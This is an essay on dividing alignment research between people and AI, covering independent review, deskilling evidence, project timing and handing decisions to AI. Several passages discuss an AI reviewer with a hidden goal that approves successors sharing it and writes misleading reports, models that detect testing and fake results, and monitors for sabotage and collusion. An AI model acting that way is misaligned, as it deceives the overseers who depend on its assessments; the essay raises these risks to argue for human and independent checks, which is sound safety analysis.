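People who favour handing decisions to AI often argue that once statistics show self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less, if at all. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had already criticised a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will replace people as the force driving society.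 According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said that people in the industry share this view because they think the change is inevitable, not because they think it is good.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. In Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) reported that Amodei wanted AI to remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, even where giving up self-determination would be more efficient or more secure. Amodei accused Axios of confusing letting AI govern society with letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that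 Amodei did not address his earlier remarks.

Amodei's distinction shows the limit of the argument from self-driving cars. Safety statistics can show that AI should do the driving, but not that it should decide where a city puts its roads. The distinction is harder to apply to alignment research. Building a sycophancy benchmark is a task that AI may soon be able to complete from start to finish, but whoever builds it also decides how far an assistant should defer to its millions of users.

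Amodei treated AI's work on its own successors as a special case. He said developers might need to slow or stop this work where people cannot supervise it adequately, because capabilities could otherwise advance faster than people can control them. This issue already arises at Anthropic, where Claude writes most of the code.

### Making different mistakes

People may also be worth keeping as reviewers even if AI is better at reviewing. Suppose a lab has 1,000 papers, each with one serious flaw, and an AI reviewer misses 5% of them. That leaves 50 flaws. A second, identical copy of the AI may miss the same 50. A person who misses 30% of flaws is six times as likely to miss one, but if the person's mistakes have nothing to do with the AI's, only 15 flaws will get past both:

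$$0.05 \times 0.30 = 0.015$$

A second reviewer's usefulness depends on how many of the flaws missed by the AI that reviewer would also miss. The table gives some possibilities, assuming that each paper takes an hour to review and that a review costs $150 from a person or $4 from the different AI.

| Second reviewer | Share of the AI's missed flaws also missed | Flaws left | Cost per extra flaw found |
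|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copy of the AI | 100% | 50 | nothing found |
| Person with independent mistakes | 30% | 15 | $4,300 |
| The same person, accepting the AI's verdict half the time | 65% | 32.5 | $8,600 |
| Person who shares most of the AI's blind spots | 90% | 45 | $30,000 |
| Different AI with independent mistakes | 10% | 5 | $89 |

The person who shares the AI's blind spots could have the same overall record as the independent one. Missing 45 of the AI's 50 missed flaws and 255 of the other 950 is still a 30% miss rate. To learn what human reviewers add, a lab therefore has to test them on flaws the AI has missed, because their overall catch rate doesn't measure this.

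Deferring to the AI does as much damage as sharing its blind spots. If the person always accepts the AI's verdict, all 50 flaws remain. Huang and colleagues modelled the X-ray readings of a clinician who caught only 9% of the AI's errors. At that rate, the person would find fewer than five of the 50. One remedy is to have people record their own verdict before they see the AI's.

This argument doesn't depend on comparative advantage. The person adds something even if AI has exactly the same lead at every task, when comparative advantage gives no basis for choosing who should review. The mistake is to measure output by the number of flaws found. If the lab counts only flaws that nobody else has found, the second copy of the AI produces nothing and the person has an absolute advantage over it.

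But the last row of the table shows that independence is a reason to want a different reviewer, not necessarily a human one. If another company's model made independent mistakes and missed only 10% of flaws, it would be better and far cheaper than the person. It is uncertain whether any model is that independent. Smith worries that a second AI may have its own subtle biases, and cites an experiment in which AI models screening résumés preferred the ones they had written themselves. That experiment is stronger evidence against using the same model twice than against using two different ones. Heidari and Mohseni argue that at least one check has to come from people who understand the work until somebody can confirm AI's reliability and aims without relying on AI.

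Extra reviewers also reject more good work. If the AI wrongly rejects 5% of sound papers and the person independently wrongly rejects 20%, requiring both to approve would reject 24% of them. That rate could be acceptable for a safety assessment, but it would be much too high for routine experiments.

### Judging a successor

An AI may have a reason to assess the next model wrongly. If it has a hidden objective, it might approve a successor that shares the objective and report problems with one that doesn't. Nobody can be sure whether the AI has a hidden objective. If people had a way to be sure, they could use it to assess the successor too.

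This conflict of interest is worse than a shared blind spot because the mistakes fall where they do most harm. Suppose the successor has one dangerous flaw. An honest AI reviewer would miss it 5% of the time, but there is a 10% chance that the reviewer is scheming and would hide it. The chance that the flaw gets through is

$$0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 1 = 14.5\%$$

A person who independently misses 30% of such flaws would cut the chance of one getting through to about 4.4%. The human check now lowers that chance by about 10 percentage points, compared with 3.5 when the AI was certainly honest. Making the AI more skilful would help surprisingly little, because even if an honest reviewer never missed anything, the flaw would still get through 10% of the time without a human check.

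The 4.4% figure is optimistic, because a scheming AI could also write its report to mislead the person. The person should therefore look at some of the raw evidence. An AI from another developer might help too, if it had no reason to favour the same successor.

None of this depends on what else the human reviewer could be doing, so it isn't about comparative advantage either. It also doesn't show that people are neutral. Mills (2026) noted in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Anthropic had gone public the week before the dispute. An employee who owns shares in an AI company can gain from a successful launch, just as a scheming AI can gain from a lenient assessment. The argument supports using reviewers from outside the company more than using human reviewers in general.

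### Keeping the ability to check

A person can check work independently only if they still know how. Comparative advantage treats each side's skill as fixed, but skill depends on practice. If a lab gives every task to whoever is better at it today, its people may be worse at checking next year.

The most direct evidence comes from medicine. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*. Four Polish clinics had introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations performed without the AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of 28 years' experience. The share of examinations in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4%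 of 795 to 22.4% of 648.

The drop may have other causes. Nobody randomly assigned the clinics to get AI, the two groups of patients differed in several ways, and the study did not report how long doctors spent looking. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, identified no other direct evidence that using AI makes clinicians perform worse when they work without it.

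A newer trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after their use of AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped. For inexperienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's rate changed significantly between the first phase and the last.

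Both studies may be right. Budzyń's doctors were still using AI for some patients, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill might be temporary. If so, a reviewer could regain the skill by working without AI for a while, though a reviewer who always has AI would never get the chance.

In medicine, the benefits of AI may outweigh the loss of skill. Zhou cites a review of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without it. If AI raises detection by 8 percentage points when it is on, and the loss of skill lowers it by 6 when AI is off, patients as a whole benefit unless AI is off more than 57% of the time. But an independent reviewer of AI is useful in the cases where the lab doesn't want to rely on AI. If the person in the 1,000-paper example lost skill in the same proportion as the Polish doctors, they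 would catch 55% of flaws instead of 70%, and 22 flaws would get through instead of 15.

People who are still learning may have more to lose, because they have less skill to fall back on. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports a randomised experiment with 354 people. Those who had help with fractions from an AI, which would give them a solution if they asked, did worse once they had to work alone.

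Other experiments suggest that how people use AI matters more than whether they use it. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 students 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, and let a random half of the groups use AI. Students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken without it, and 3.9 points higher a week later. The gains lasted for students who had asked AI to explain things. Students who had AI write for them handed in better essays at first, but this advantage was gone a week later. Contractor and Reyes also cite a study in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones.

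None of these experiments lasted long enough to show whether somebody can become a good alignment researcher without doing the routine work. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) points out that much scientific training is a by-product of delegation. A senior scientist asks a junior one to run some simulations and interpret them, and the junior one learns which results deserve a second look. If AI runs the simulations, somebody has to teach this separately. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends that students reproduce known results by hand, much as children still learn arithmetic despite having calculators. Automation could also make training easier, since it can free time for mentoring, as *The Human Guarantee* (2026), an open letter from early-career geoscientists, observes.

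A lab could keep people skilled at one kind of check and still lose the ability to judge the research as a whole. *The Division of Understanding* (Bonomi, 2026) models an economy in which people learn from their jobs and use what they learn when they vote. At a port, for example, a customs officer knows about inspections and a crane operator about unloading, but a coordinator has to understand how the parts fit together. If AI's comparative advantage is in coordination, firms in the model use it there, people move into narrower jobs, and fewer of them understand policies that affect the whole system. Because wages do not reflect the value of informed voters, firms may automate coordination for a small gain in output even when society would be better off if they automated the specialists' work.

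Bonomi's evidence that jobs shape political knowledge is only correlational. But an alignment team could similarly limit what its members know by having AI combine results while each person checks only one type of paper. No person would then be in a position to notice that ten papers all depended on the same theory.

If AI is better at everything, people's skill at checking AI is practically useful only if there is some other reason to want a human check. Heidari and Mohseni would add that understanding is valuable in itself, and that a society can't contest or correct what it doesn't understand. A lab that accepts none of these reasons can stop maintaining the skill.

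### What human control costs

Keeping a decision with people may achieve nothing. A manager who approves 200 AI recommendations in a row may have a very good AI, or may have stopped reading. Mills reported that Amodei accused unnamed rival executives of repeating slogans about "human control and agency" without doing anything different in their products. Any lab could check itself for this fault by slipping a few recommendations with known, serious flaws into the pile and seeing whether the manager rejects them. Heidari and Mohseni ask that people set the standards for AI's proposals, give reasons for accepting them and have real power to refuse.

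Human decisions also take time. If AI could find a cure years sooner by working alone, insisting on human-led research would lead to more deaths. Heidari and Mohseni answer that society can use a treatment before anyone understands it, as it did with general anaesthesia for more than a century. They accept that speed may matter more than understanding in an extreme emergency. But unlike anaesthesia, which had a long record of working on patients, a new AI system has no such record before its release.

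A rough calculation can show how much delay is reasonable. Suppose one new system in a hundred has a dangerous flaw that would cause $100 billion of damage, and a human review makes the flaw 10 percentage points less likely to get through, as in the example of the scheming reviewer. The review is then worth about $100 million. If each day of delay costs $10 million, the review justifies a delay of up to ten days. If the AI reviewer were known to be honest, the human review would justify a delay of only about three and a half days.

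People may also choose badly. They can be biased or captured by a narrow interest, and letting them decide means accepting that they will sometimes be wrong. A lab can reduce the damage by treating the mistake of blocking a safe release differently from the mistake of releasing an unsafe system. It could let a person stop a release that AI recommends, but require anyone who wants to release a system against the AI's advice to explain why in public. People would keep the final decision, and outsiders would know when they had ignored a warning.

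### What would be lost if AI did it?

A team that wants to keep a task for people should be able to say what would be lost if AI did it, even assuming that AI would do it better. It isn't enough to say that people have always done the task, which doesn't identify a loss, or that they are good at it, since AI is assumed to be better. A good answer also shows how much of the task people need to keep, which is often a small part.

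| Task | What would be lost if AI did it | What people need to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to release or pause a system | A decision by people who must answer for it | The decision itself; AI can prepare the case for each side |
| Choosing how an AI should behave | The chance for those affected to argue about it and decide | The standard; AI can propose options and build the tests |
| Assessing a successor | A judge with no stake in the successor's hidden goals | An independent review of some of the raw evidence |
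| Reviewing routine papers | Flaws that only people would catch, and practice at catching them | A sample, reviewed before they see the AI's verdict |
| Choosing the next experiment | Probably nothing | Enough to train new researchers |
| Writing experiment code | Probably nothing | Enough to understand what the code does |

Researchers are most likely to dispute the entry on choosing the next experiment, since many of them see it as central to their job. If they object that AI chooses badly, a trial can settle the question, and Chen and colleagues found no clear benefit from human-set directions on the failures they studied. If they object that the choice determines what AI will be used for, the decision belongs in one of the first two rows. If they object because they would miss doing it, that is a preference in Susskind's sense, and the lab can decide how much weight to give it.

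## Choosing what people should do now and what can wait

A lab that knows which tasks to assign to people still has to decide what those people should do first. AI will shorten some projects far more than others, and time spent now on projects that AI will soon make quick leaves less for those that will stay slow.

### Two projects and a thousand hours

Suppose a team wants to finish an experimental project and a conceptual one, each of which would take 1,000 human hours today. With next year's AI, the experimental project would take 20 human hours and the conceptual one 500. The team has 1,000 hours before then, enough to finish one of the projects.

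If today's team does the experimental project now, the conceptual project will take 500 hours next year. If it does the conceptual project now, the experimental one will take 20. Next year's team is better at both, as Portugal was at cloth and wine in Ricardo's example. But today's team gives up one conceptual project by doing the experimental one, while next year's team gives up only a twenty-fifth of one (20 hours out of 500). Today's team therefore has a comparative advantage in the conceptual project.

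To compare projects of different sizes, let $n_i$ be the human hours that project $i$ would take now and $l_i$ the hours it would take later. An hour spent on the project now saves

$$\frac{l_i}{n_i}$$

hours later. That is half an hour for the conceptual project and just over a minute for the experimental one. If the team will eventually do everything on its list, it should start with the highest ratio.

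Some work has a ratio close to 1 because AI will hardly shorten it. Hobbhahn (2025), in *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, gives examples such as improving physical security, changing an organisation's habits and persuading a company to set aside computing power for safety. By this rule, such work should come before even the conceptual project.

The hours saved may also be worth more than the hours spent. Hobbhahn thinks that a period of between three months and three years could largely determine whether AI turns out well. For a team of four, 20 hours of work takes less than a day, while 500 hours takes about three weeks of full-time work, or nearly a quarter of three months.

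The order can reverse if one project depends on the other. Suppose the experimental project tests whether a monitor can catch an AI that sabotages its work, and the team can't safely use next year's AI without the result. If the team did the conceptual project first, it would have to spend 1,000 hours next year running the whole test by hand. If it ran the test first, it would have only the 500 hours of conceptual work left.

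Often a team won't know whether it needs the result. If the chance that it does is $p$, doing the conceptual project first leaves an average of

$$20(1-p) + 1000p$$

hours. This is more than 500 if $p$ is above 49%. The team should run the test first at a lower chance than that if it might be tempted to use the AI without the result, since it would then risk a disaster as well as extra work.

### Jenner's argument

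Erik Jenner, then a PhD student in AI safety at Berkeley, applied this reasoning to his own research in an online comment posted no later than 26 April 2024. He was working on interpretability and on mechanistic anomaly detection, which looks inside a model for signs that it produced an answer for an unusual reason. He worried that it was the wrong time for this work.

He was worried because future AI looked well suited to doing much of the work, and people might not need the results to use that AI safely. If both are true, the work can wait. If people need the results before they can use the AI safely, they face the same dependency as the team with the untested monitor.

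Jenner thought people should instead work on less speculative ways to use early, powerful AI safely. His example was control evaluations, which test whether a lab's safeguards would hold even if its AI tried to get around them. He also thought people should do the work that early AI would speed up least but that later systems would need.

Ideally, he added, this second kind of work would let AI take on further work. For example, it may be hard to get AI to work out what counts as a good explanation of a model's behaviour, but once people have a precise definition, AI can search for explanations that meet it.

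Defining a problem in this way can save more time than solving it. Suppose 200 hours of work now would turn the conceptual project into a precise question that next year's team could answer in 50 hours instead of 500. Each hour spent defining the problem would save 2.25 hours later, compared with half an hour saved for each hour spent finishing the project by hand. With 1,000 hours, the team could define five such projects and save 2,250 hours.

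Jenner's own estimates of future speedups were less extreme than those in the example. In *How my views on AI have changed over the last 1.5 years* (2024), he could imagine AI making much machine-learning research ten times faster or more, but some kinds perhaps only twice as fast, especially those that involve a lot of thinking and little coding. At those rates, doing the conceptual project first would leave 100 hours of work, up from 20 in the example but still far less than the 500 left by the opposite order. A dependency would justify reversing the order if its probability were above 44%, rather than 49%.

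One of Jenner's two reservations was that concepts develop poorly without experiments, so some experimental work may be worth doing by hand even if AI could soon do it. For example, 200 hours of small experiments would be worth running today if they stopped the conceptual team from wasting 300 hours on a bad idea, even though the same experiments might take only four hours next year. Jenner expected such experiments to differ in kind and amount from experiments run for their own sake.

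He also didn't trust his forecasts of what AI would automate. He suggested that the forecasts should shift the mix of research somewhat, but perhaps not make it extremely different from what people would choose if they ignored automation.

Uncertainty alone doesn't justify doing part of each project now. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the team has its two forecasts the wrong way round. Doing the conceptual project first leaves an average of 164 hours of work, and doing the experimental one first leaves 356, so the conceptual project still goes first. Doing part of each makes sense if time runs short later. If the team will have only 300 hours next year, doing the conceptual project first gives it a 30% chance of not finishing. If it does half of each project now, it will have 260 hours of work left whichever forecast is right.

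### Scoring ten areas of research

In January 2026, one forecaster tried to work out whether AI would speed up safety research or capabilities research tenfold first. He scored five areas of each on seven factors, from 1 to 10, with a higher score meaning that AI would speed up the area more easily. The overall score is a weighted average:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_f w_f s_f}{\sum_f w_f}$$

where $s_f$ is the area's score on factor $f$ and $w_f$ is the weight of that factor.

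The forecaster gave a weight of 2.5 each to the quality of feedback and to how much labour, rather than computing power, limits progress. He gave 1.5 to reliance on engineering rather than insight, and 1 to the shortness of tasks. Companies' incentive to automate the area (0.5), the risk of sabotage by scheming AI (0.4) and the amount of training data (0.2) counted for much less. He skimmed papers and read AI-written reports on the daily work in each area, then averaged his own scores with those of three chatbots, giving his own more weight.

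These are the results for safety research, with the four heaviest factors:

| Area | Short tasks | Engineering over insight | Feedback | Limited by labour | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability evaluations | 7.62 | 7.56 | 3.62 | 7.62 | 5.93 |
| AI control | 6.25 | 6.06 | 4.38 | 8.12 | 5.78 |
| Interpretability | 7.62 | 4.56 | 3.88 | 7.88 | 5.53 |
| Scalable oversight | 4.00 | 5.00 | 3.88 | 6.75 | 4.76 |
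| Alignment theory | 2.12 | 1.50 | 1.38 | 10.00 | 4.04 |

The average is 5.21. The five areas of capabilities research average 6.45. They range from 5.37 for new pre-training methods to 7.35 for agent scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. The forecaster concluded that most capabilities research would speed up first, mainly because it has clearer measures of success. He spent about a week on the exercise and called the result very uncertain.

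The scores suggest starting with theory and leaving evaluations for later. But 72% of theory's weighted total comes from one factor, theorists' low need for computing power. Without that factor, theory would score 1.6 and scalable oversight, the next lowest, 3.9. An average lets one strength make up for several weaknesses, which seems wrong here because plentiful labour doesn't help much if nobody can tell whether it is making progress.

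The feedback score for theory also covers very different kinds of work. Carlsmith groups mathematics with normal science because people have strong methods for checking it. Researchers can state some parts of alignment theory as theorems, so AI could speed up those parts long before the rest.

One reader of the forecast pointed out that a large quantity of mediocre work is useful in some areas. A thousand clumsy attempts to hide a back door in code can help train a monitor, but a thousand mediocre ideas for pre-training are nearly worthless. This would raise the score for AI control. Another argued that capabilities researchers will soon have to test their models on tasks that take weeks, while safety researchers can still learn a lot from short ones.

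Even good scores would let a team rank projects but not weigh a dependency, because the scores aren't ratios of hours. A team can't tell from 5.93 and 4.04 whether AI will speed up evaluations twice as much as theory or fifty times as much.

### Five questions before a handover

A high score means AI could do the research quickly, but the research may not be worth doing quickly. Another writer on alignment proposed judging a research direction by how easily people can fool themselves about their progress, how many parts can proceed at once, whether it breaks into short tasks, how directly it leads towards aligning superintelligent AI, and whether AI companies can see its value.

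Interpretability research shows why self-deception matters. A few years ago, researchers could publish impressive results, without cheating, from methods that explained perhaps half of some behaviour in a model, though the part that mattered for safety may have been in the last 1%. If AI had produced ten times as many of those results, the field would perhaps have understood models no better.

So the 20 hours in the example are only the time needed to finish the experimental project. If the team is measuring the wrong thing, the project will be useless however quickly the team finishes it. The team should check that it knows what to measure before it leaves the experiments for later.

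If companies direct most of the AI labour, they may never assign any to a research direction they don't respect, even if AI is well suited to it. People who want AI to take up such a direction may need to spend some of their time now making the case for it.

### The forecasts against the record

By late 2026, the forecaster's emphasis on feedback looked right, because AI had beaten researchers' ideas for reducing failures that benchmarks already measure. The same experiments give some reason to doubt that AI is short of insight. When Chen and colleagues had agents reject their own less original ideas, an AI judge rated the winning method for reducing sycophancy 64 for novelty, up from 39, compared with 36 for the human ideas. But the more original method did worse in behavioural audits.

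Chen and colleagues also expect the speedup to shrink. Their agents could try hundreds of methods because each was quick to train. Some failures may appear only after an AI has worked for days, and experiments on those failures will take far longer. The 50-fold saving in the example could therefore be right for today's experiments but too high for the most important ones.

Agents did much worse with whole research questions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, with six days and $3,000 in model credits for each. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then reviewed the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers clearly rejected both of the agents' papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

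The agents proposed directions much like the human researchers' and tested them on small or artificial datasets. They dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of their credits unspent. When AI reviewers pointed out serious flaws, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the study. The human projects had taken months, while Africa's middle forecast was that AI would manage tasks of about two days by October 2026.

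Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew they were reading AI-written work. A second run with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways, so the problem was probably not specific to one model. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, which may do better.

The scores look most doubtful for evaluations. They ranked highest among the safety areas, partly because the forecaster considered them mostly engineering. But *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that people still play a pivotal role in creating benchmarks, especially in coming up with ideas. Si and colleagues also found that AI's ideas resembled the human ones least for papers on benchmarks and evaluation.

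Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, classifies choosing and designing measures as conceptual research, because AI may learn to run experiments long before it can tell what they should measure. He doesn't think alignment researchers need to hurry to automate experiments, since companies will develop the same skills for capabilities research. Good measures become more valuable as experiments become easier to run, so people should work on the measures now.

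That fits the earlier calculation, in which defining a project saved more time than finishing it. But Cotton-Barratt warns that people may learn to build aligned systems before they can measure alignment accurately. If so, having AI optimise for the best available measure could produce worse systems than following people's best guess about how to train them.

### Whether to start with experiments

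Jenner and Cotton-Barratt both favour doing conceptual work early. Carlsmith points out that experiments can make conceptual work easier to hand over to AI, because people judge such work poorly and experiments can test ways of judging it better.

For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data, then test whether physicists from other fields, who can't evaluate string theory, can use the AI to reach the same results. Or they could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether AI helps people find them. Bowkis and colleagues propose similar tests, using tasks that experts can judge but other people can't, and finished research that the AI hasn't seen.

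Suppose such experiments cut the time the conceptual project would take later from 500 hours to 100. Doing the experimental project now would then leave next year's team 100 hours of work, while doing the conceptual one now would still leave only the 20 hours needed to run the experiments. Carlsmith's argument makes the choice much less important here, but it doesn't reverse it.

If nobody could trust AI with conceptual research until the experiments were done, the choice would be reversed. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build AI capable of doing all of alignment research without a major conceptual advance first, mainly by running the kinds of experiments they already run. If he is right, more experimental work belongs in Jenner's category of things people need before they can use AI safely. Carlsmith doesn't argue for a particular balance between conceptual and experimental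 work.

Hobbhahn also wants people to start automating now, but he distinguishes two kinds of automation. In pipeline automation, AI carries out a procedure that people designed, such as generating tests or attacking a monitor. In research automation, AI also chooses and develops the ideas. He thought in April 2025 that AI was ready for many pipelines but doubted that it was ready for research automation.

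Hobbhahn's ideal is a pipeline that improves as soon as somebody plugs in a new model. For monitoring, a lab would prepare tests of whether a model hides its abilities, colludes with other models or is badly misaligned. The lab would run these tests on each new model and, if it passed, immediately put it to work on safety. A model that can detect that it is being tested can fake good results, so Hobbhahn would have researchers learn to measure that awareness first.

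He expects later AI to make almost all of this preparation obsolete. But a pipeline that takes 200 hours to build today and 20 next year is worth building now if it saves more than 180 hours before next year. Going by the simple ratio would mean waiting, but the ratio leaves out the time people save by using the pipeline in the meantime.

Hobbhahn also advised researchers to write detailed proposals for AI to carry out later. That advice has held up less well than his advice to prepare measures, because human proposals made no clear difference to Chen and colleagues' agents. Such proposals may still help with problems nobody has defined properly yet.

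### Work that people won't finish

Some conceptual research would take people decades. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) argues that such work can be worthwhile even if powerful AI is only a few years away, because AI can continue it. The essay's main examples are decision theory and agent foundations, the attempt to describe agents and their goals mathematically. If people have a partly developed theory, they can tell AI what to work on and rely less on its judgement of what is promising.

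A commenter replied that short timelines probably cut the value of such research by a factor of ten. The research also takes time from work on existing systems or on policy, and a mistaken theory could send AI in the wrong direction. The commenter also suspected that theorists had a motive for believing the argument.

In the two-project example, conceptual work could still save more time than the experimental project after a discount of that size. An hour of conceptual work now saves half an hour later if AI can use all of it, and three minutes if AI can use only a tenth. An hour on the experimental project saves about a minute. The commenter's objection is much stronger if the alternative to conceptual work is something people need before they can safely use AI.

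Others disagreed about who would get to continue the work. One commenter expected companies to keep most of their computing power for their own research, so theorists would have to convince company leaders first. Another thought at least one company would keep selling access to models nearly as good as its best, which would let theorists direct the AI themselves.

### Adding or multiplying

The value of work done now also depends on how it combines with AI's work. Gietelink Oldenziel (2025), in *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, contrasts two models. In the additive model, alignment requires a certain amount of research, and people and AI each do some of it. In the multiplicative model, people direct and judge AI's research, so the better they understand the subject, the more they get out of AI.

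Suppose people have done 100 units of research and another year would add 10. In the additive model, AI later adds 1,000 units. In the multiplicative model, AI later multiplies whatever people have done by 11. Without the extra year, the total is 1,100 units in both models.

| Model | Total without the extra year | Total with it | Value of the year | Value if AI contributes twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
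| Additive | 1,100 | 1,110 | 10 | 10 |
| Multiplicative | 1,100 | 1,210 | 110 | 210 |

In the last column, AI adds 2,000 units or multiplies by 21. As AI improves, the year becomes a smaller part of the total in the additive model, but it is worth more in the multiplicative model because it always adds 10%.

One reply to Gietelink Oldenziel accepted that people's ability to direct AI might limit research, but argued that people should work on oversight instead of expertise. Fear of a catastrophe might stop a lab from using its best AI long before a shortage of expert supervisors did. In the example, if safer methods let people use a slightly better AI and so raised the multiplier from 11 to 12, they would add 100 units, about as much as the extra year of research. Every other team could use the same methods.

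Gietelink Oldenziel answered that nobody can yet measure catastrophic risk well enough to say that one method allows stronger AI than another at the same risk, and that learning to measure it that well would take fundamental research. The critic thought a safety team could at least judge whether two plans worried it equally. This standard is usable, but its value depends on how much the team understands.

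Evidence from 2026 suggests that the contributions of human and AI research add together on some tasks and multiply on others. Agents needed little direction from people on failures with good benchmarks, so the contributions there mostly add. When people create new benchmarks with AI, their ideas still shape everything the agents do afterwards, so the effect is closer to multiplying.

The multiplication lasts only while people direct the work. A researcher who sees only a 20% chance of still directing it when the later AI arrives should value the extra year at 30 units on average ($0.2 \times 110 + 0.8 \times 10$), which is still three times its value in the additive model.

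## Moving tasks to AI as it improves

People can lose their comparative advantage in a task without getting any worse at it. In the two-task example, the AI could run 20 experiments or make two judgements an hour, while a person could run one experiment or make one judgement, so people did the judging. Suppose a new AI can run 100 experiments or make 200 judgements an hour, making it five times as productive as the old one at experiments and 100 times as productive at judging.

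| Task | Person's output relative to old AI's | Person's output relative to new AI's |
|---|---|---|
| Running experiments | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Judging results | 0.5 | 0.005 |

People should now run experiments rather than judge. In ten hours, the new AI produces 667 findings on its own. Ten human hours add 6.7 findings if the person runs experiments, but only 3.3 if the person keeps judging, which is fewer than the five the person could produce alone. An hour of human work now frees 0.01 AI-hours, down from 0.5. At $4 per AI-hour, the freed time is worth four cents, down from $2.

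Leaving the judging to people is therefore a temporary arrangement. In this example, it ends when AI can make more judgements in an hour than it can run experiments, because a person does equally many of each. The old AI could run ten times as many experiments in an hour as it could make judgements. If its output of judgements doubled every four months and its output of experiments doubled every year, the gap would close in about 20 months. These numbers are invented, but judging could plausibly speed up more than experimenting, since some experiments have to run for days however quickly AI thinks.

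### Sharing computing power

So far, we have assumed that an experiment done by a person uses only human time. In practice, people and AI often train models on the same chips. Suppose that, of the 0.01 AI-hours the new AI uses per experiment, 0.002 go to the AI's own work and 0.008 to running the job. A person who sets up the experiment still has to run the job, so this frees only 0.002 AI-hours. Judging a result frees 0.005, so people should keep judging after all.

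In general, the computing power that an hour of human work frees is

$$h_i\,(u^A_i - u^H_i)$$

where $h_i$ is how much of task $i$ a person does in an hour, $u^A_i$ is the computing power AI needs for one unit of the task, and $u^H_i$ is what a person needs. If computing power is the main limit, people should do the task for which this figure is highest. In the example, they should switch to experiments only if running the job takes up less than half of the 0.01 AI-hours.

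The figure can also be negative. If a person's less efficient code increased the computing power needed for the job to the equivalent of 0.012 AI-hours, each experiment the person ran would use more computing power than it freed, and the team would get more findings if the person ran none.

### Who invents the measures

Bowkis and colleagues sketch two stages in the automation of alignment research.

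| Job | Early stage | Later stage |
|---|---|---|
| Setting targets and directions | People | People steer and allocate resources; AI proposes directions |
| Inventing measures | People | AI |
| Improving results on those measures | AI | AI |
| Assembling the overall safety assessment | People | Increasingly AI |
| Evaluating the finished research | People | People |

In the early stage, people judge whether results will hold outside the experiment, whether a model has merely learned to score well, and whether there is enough evidence. The overall safety assessment can be informal. Bowkis and colleagues note that a lab might rely partly on a survey of its research staff, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4.6.

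By the later stage, people resemble a funding body that reviews what its grants have produced. AI comes up with whole approaches, such as weak-to-strong supervision, and the metrics for measuring progress on them. Its safety assessments look familiar at first but later rely on concepts that people don't know.

The experiments of 2026 mostly belong to the early stage, because people chose the benchmarks and AI tried to do well on them. Handing over the invention of measures would be a much bigger step than handing over another kind of experiment, because a flaw in a measure affects every study that optimises for it rather than a single result. If many studies will use a measure, people may want to keep checking it long after they have stopped checking the studies.

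The assessment also gets harder with each round. Bowkis and colleagues point out that if the next agent will do alignment research too, the people assessing it have to estimate whether its research will be good enough for assessing the agent after that.

Labs can hand measures and assessments over to AI at different times. If AI does both, the same blind spot could lead it to produce a bad measure and then miss the problem in its assessment. A lab can reduce this risk by having people keep one of the two jobs until it has tested AI on the other.

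### Deferring to AI

In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (February 2026), from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt considers what happens if people then defer to AI, meaning that AI does virtually all the work of building and aligning its successors, deals with outside threats and makes strategic decisions. He thinks doing this in a rush would be hugely risky and would much prefer to buy more time, but he thinks a rushed handover is probably the best option for a developer that can't.

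The AI would have to be roughly as good as top human experts at safety research, including confusing conceptual work, and at making decisions when feedback is poor. It could be worse at some subtasks if its strengths elsewhere made up for it. Greenblatt's baseline for alignment is a group of fairly virtuous safety researchers. The AI must not be scheming, must let people correct it or shut it down, and must make a real effort on work that nobody can check. Its alignment would have to hold while thousands of copies or more worked for months at perhaps 50 times human speed.

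The first such AI would not have to be perfect. Greenblatt hopes that if it is good enough, it will make its successors wiser and better aligned, and they will do the same for theirs. He is fairly confident that something like this can happen, but less sure how hard it is to get a first AI that is good enough.

A lab can also defer to AI fully on some tasks while supervising it closely on others. Greenblatt expects this to be important well before labs defer to AI on everything. If people could trust AI with everything except strategy, they could keep making strategic decisions until a later model was ready.

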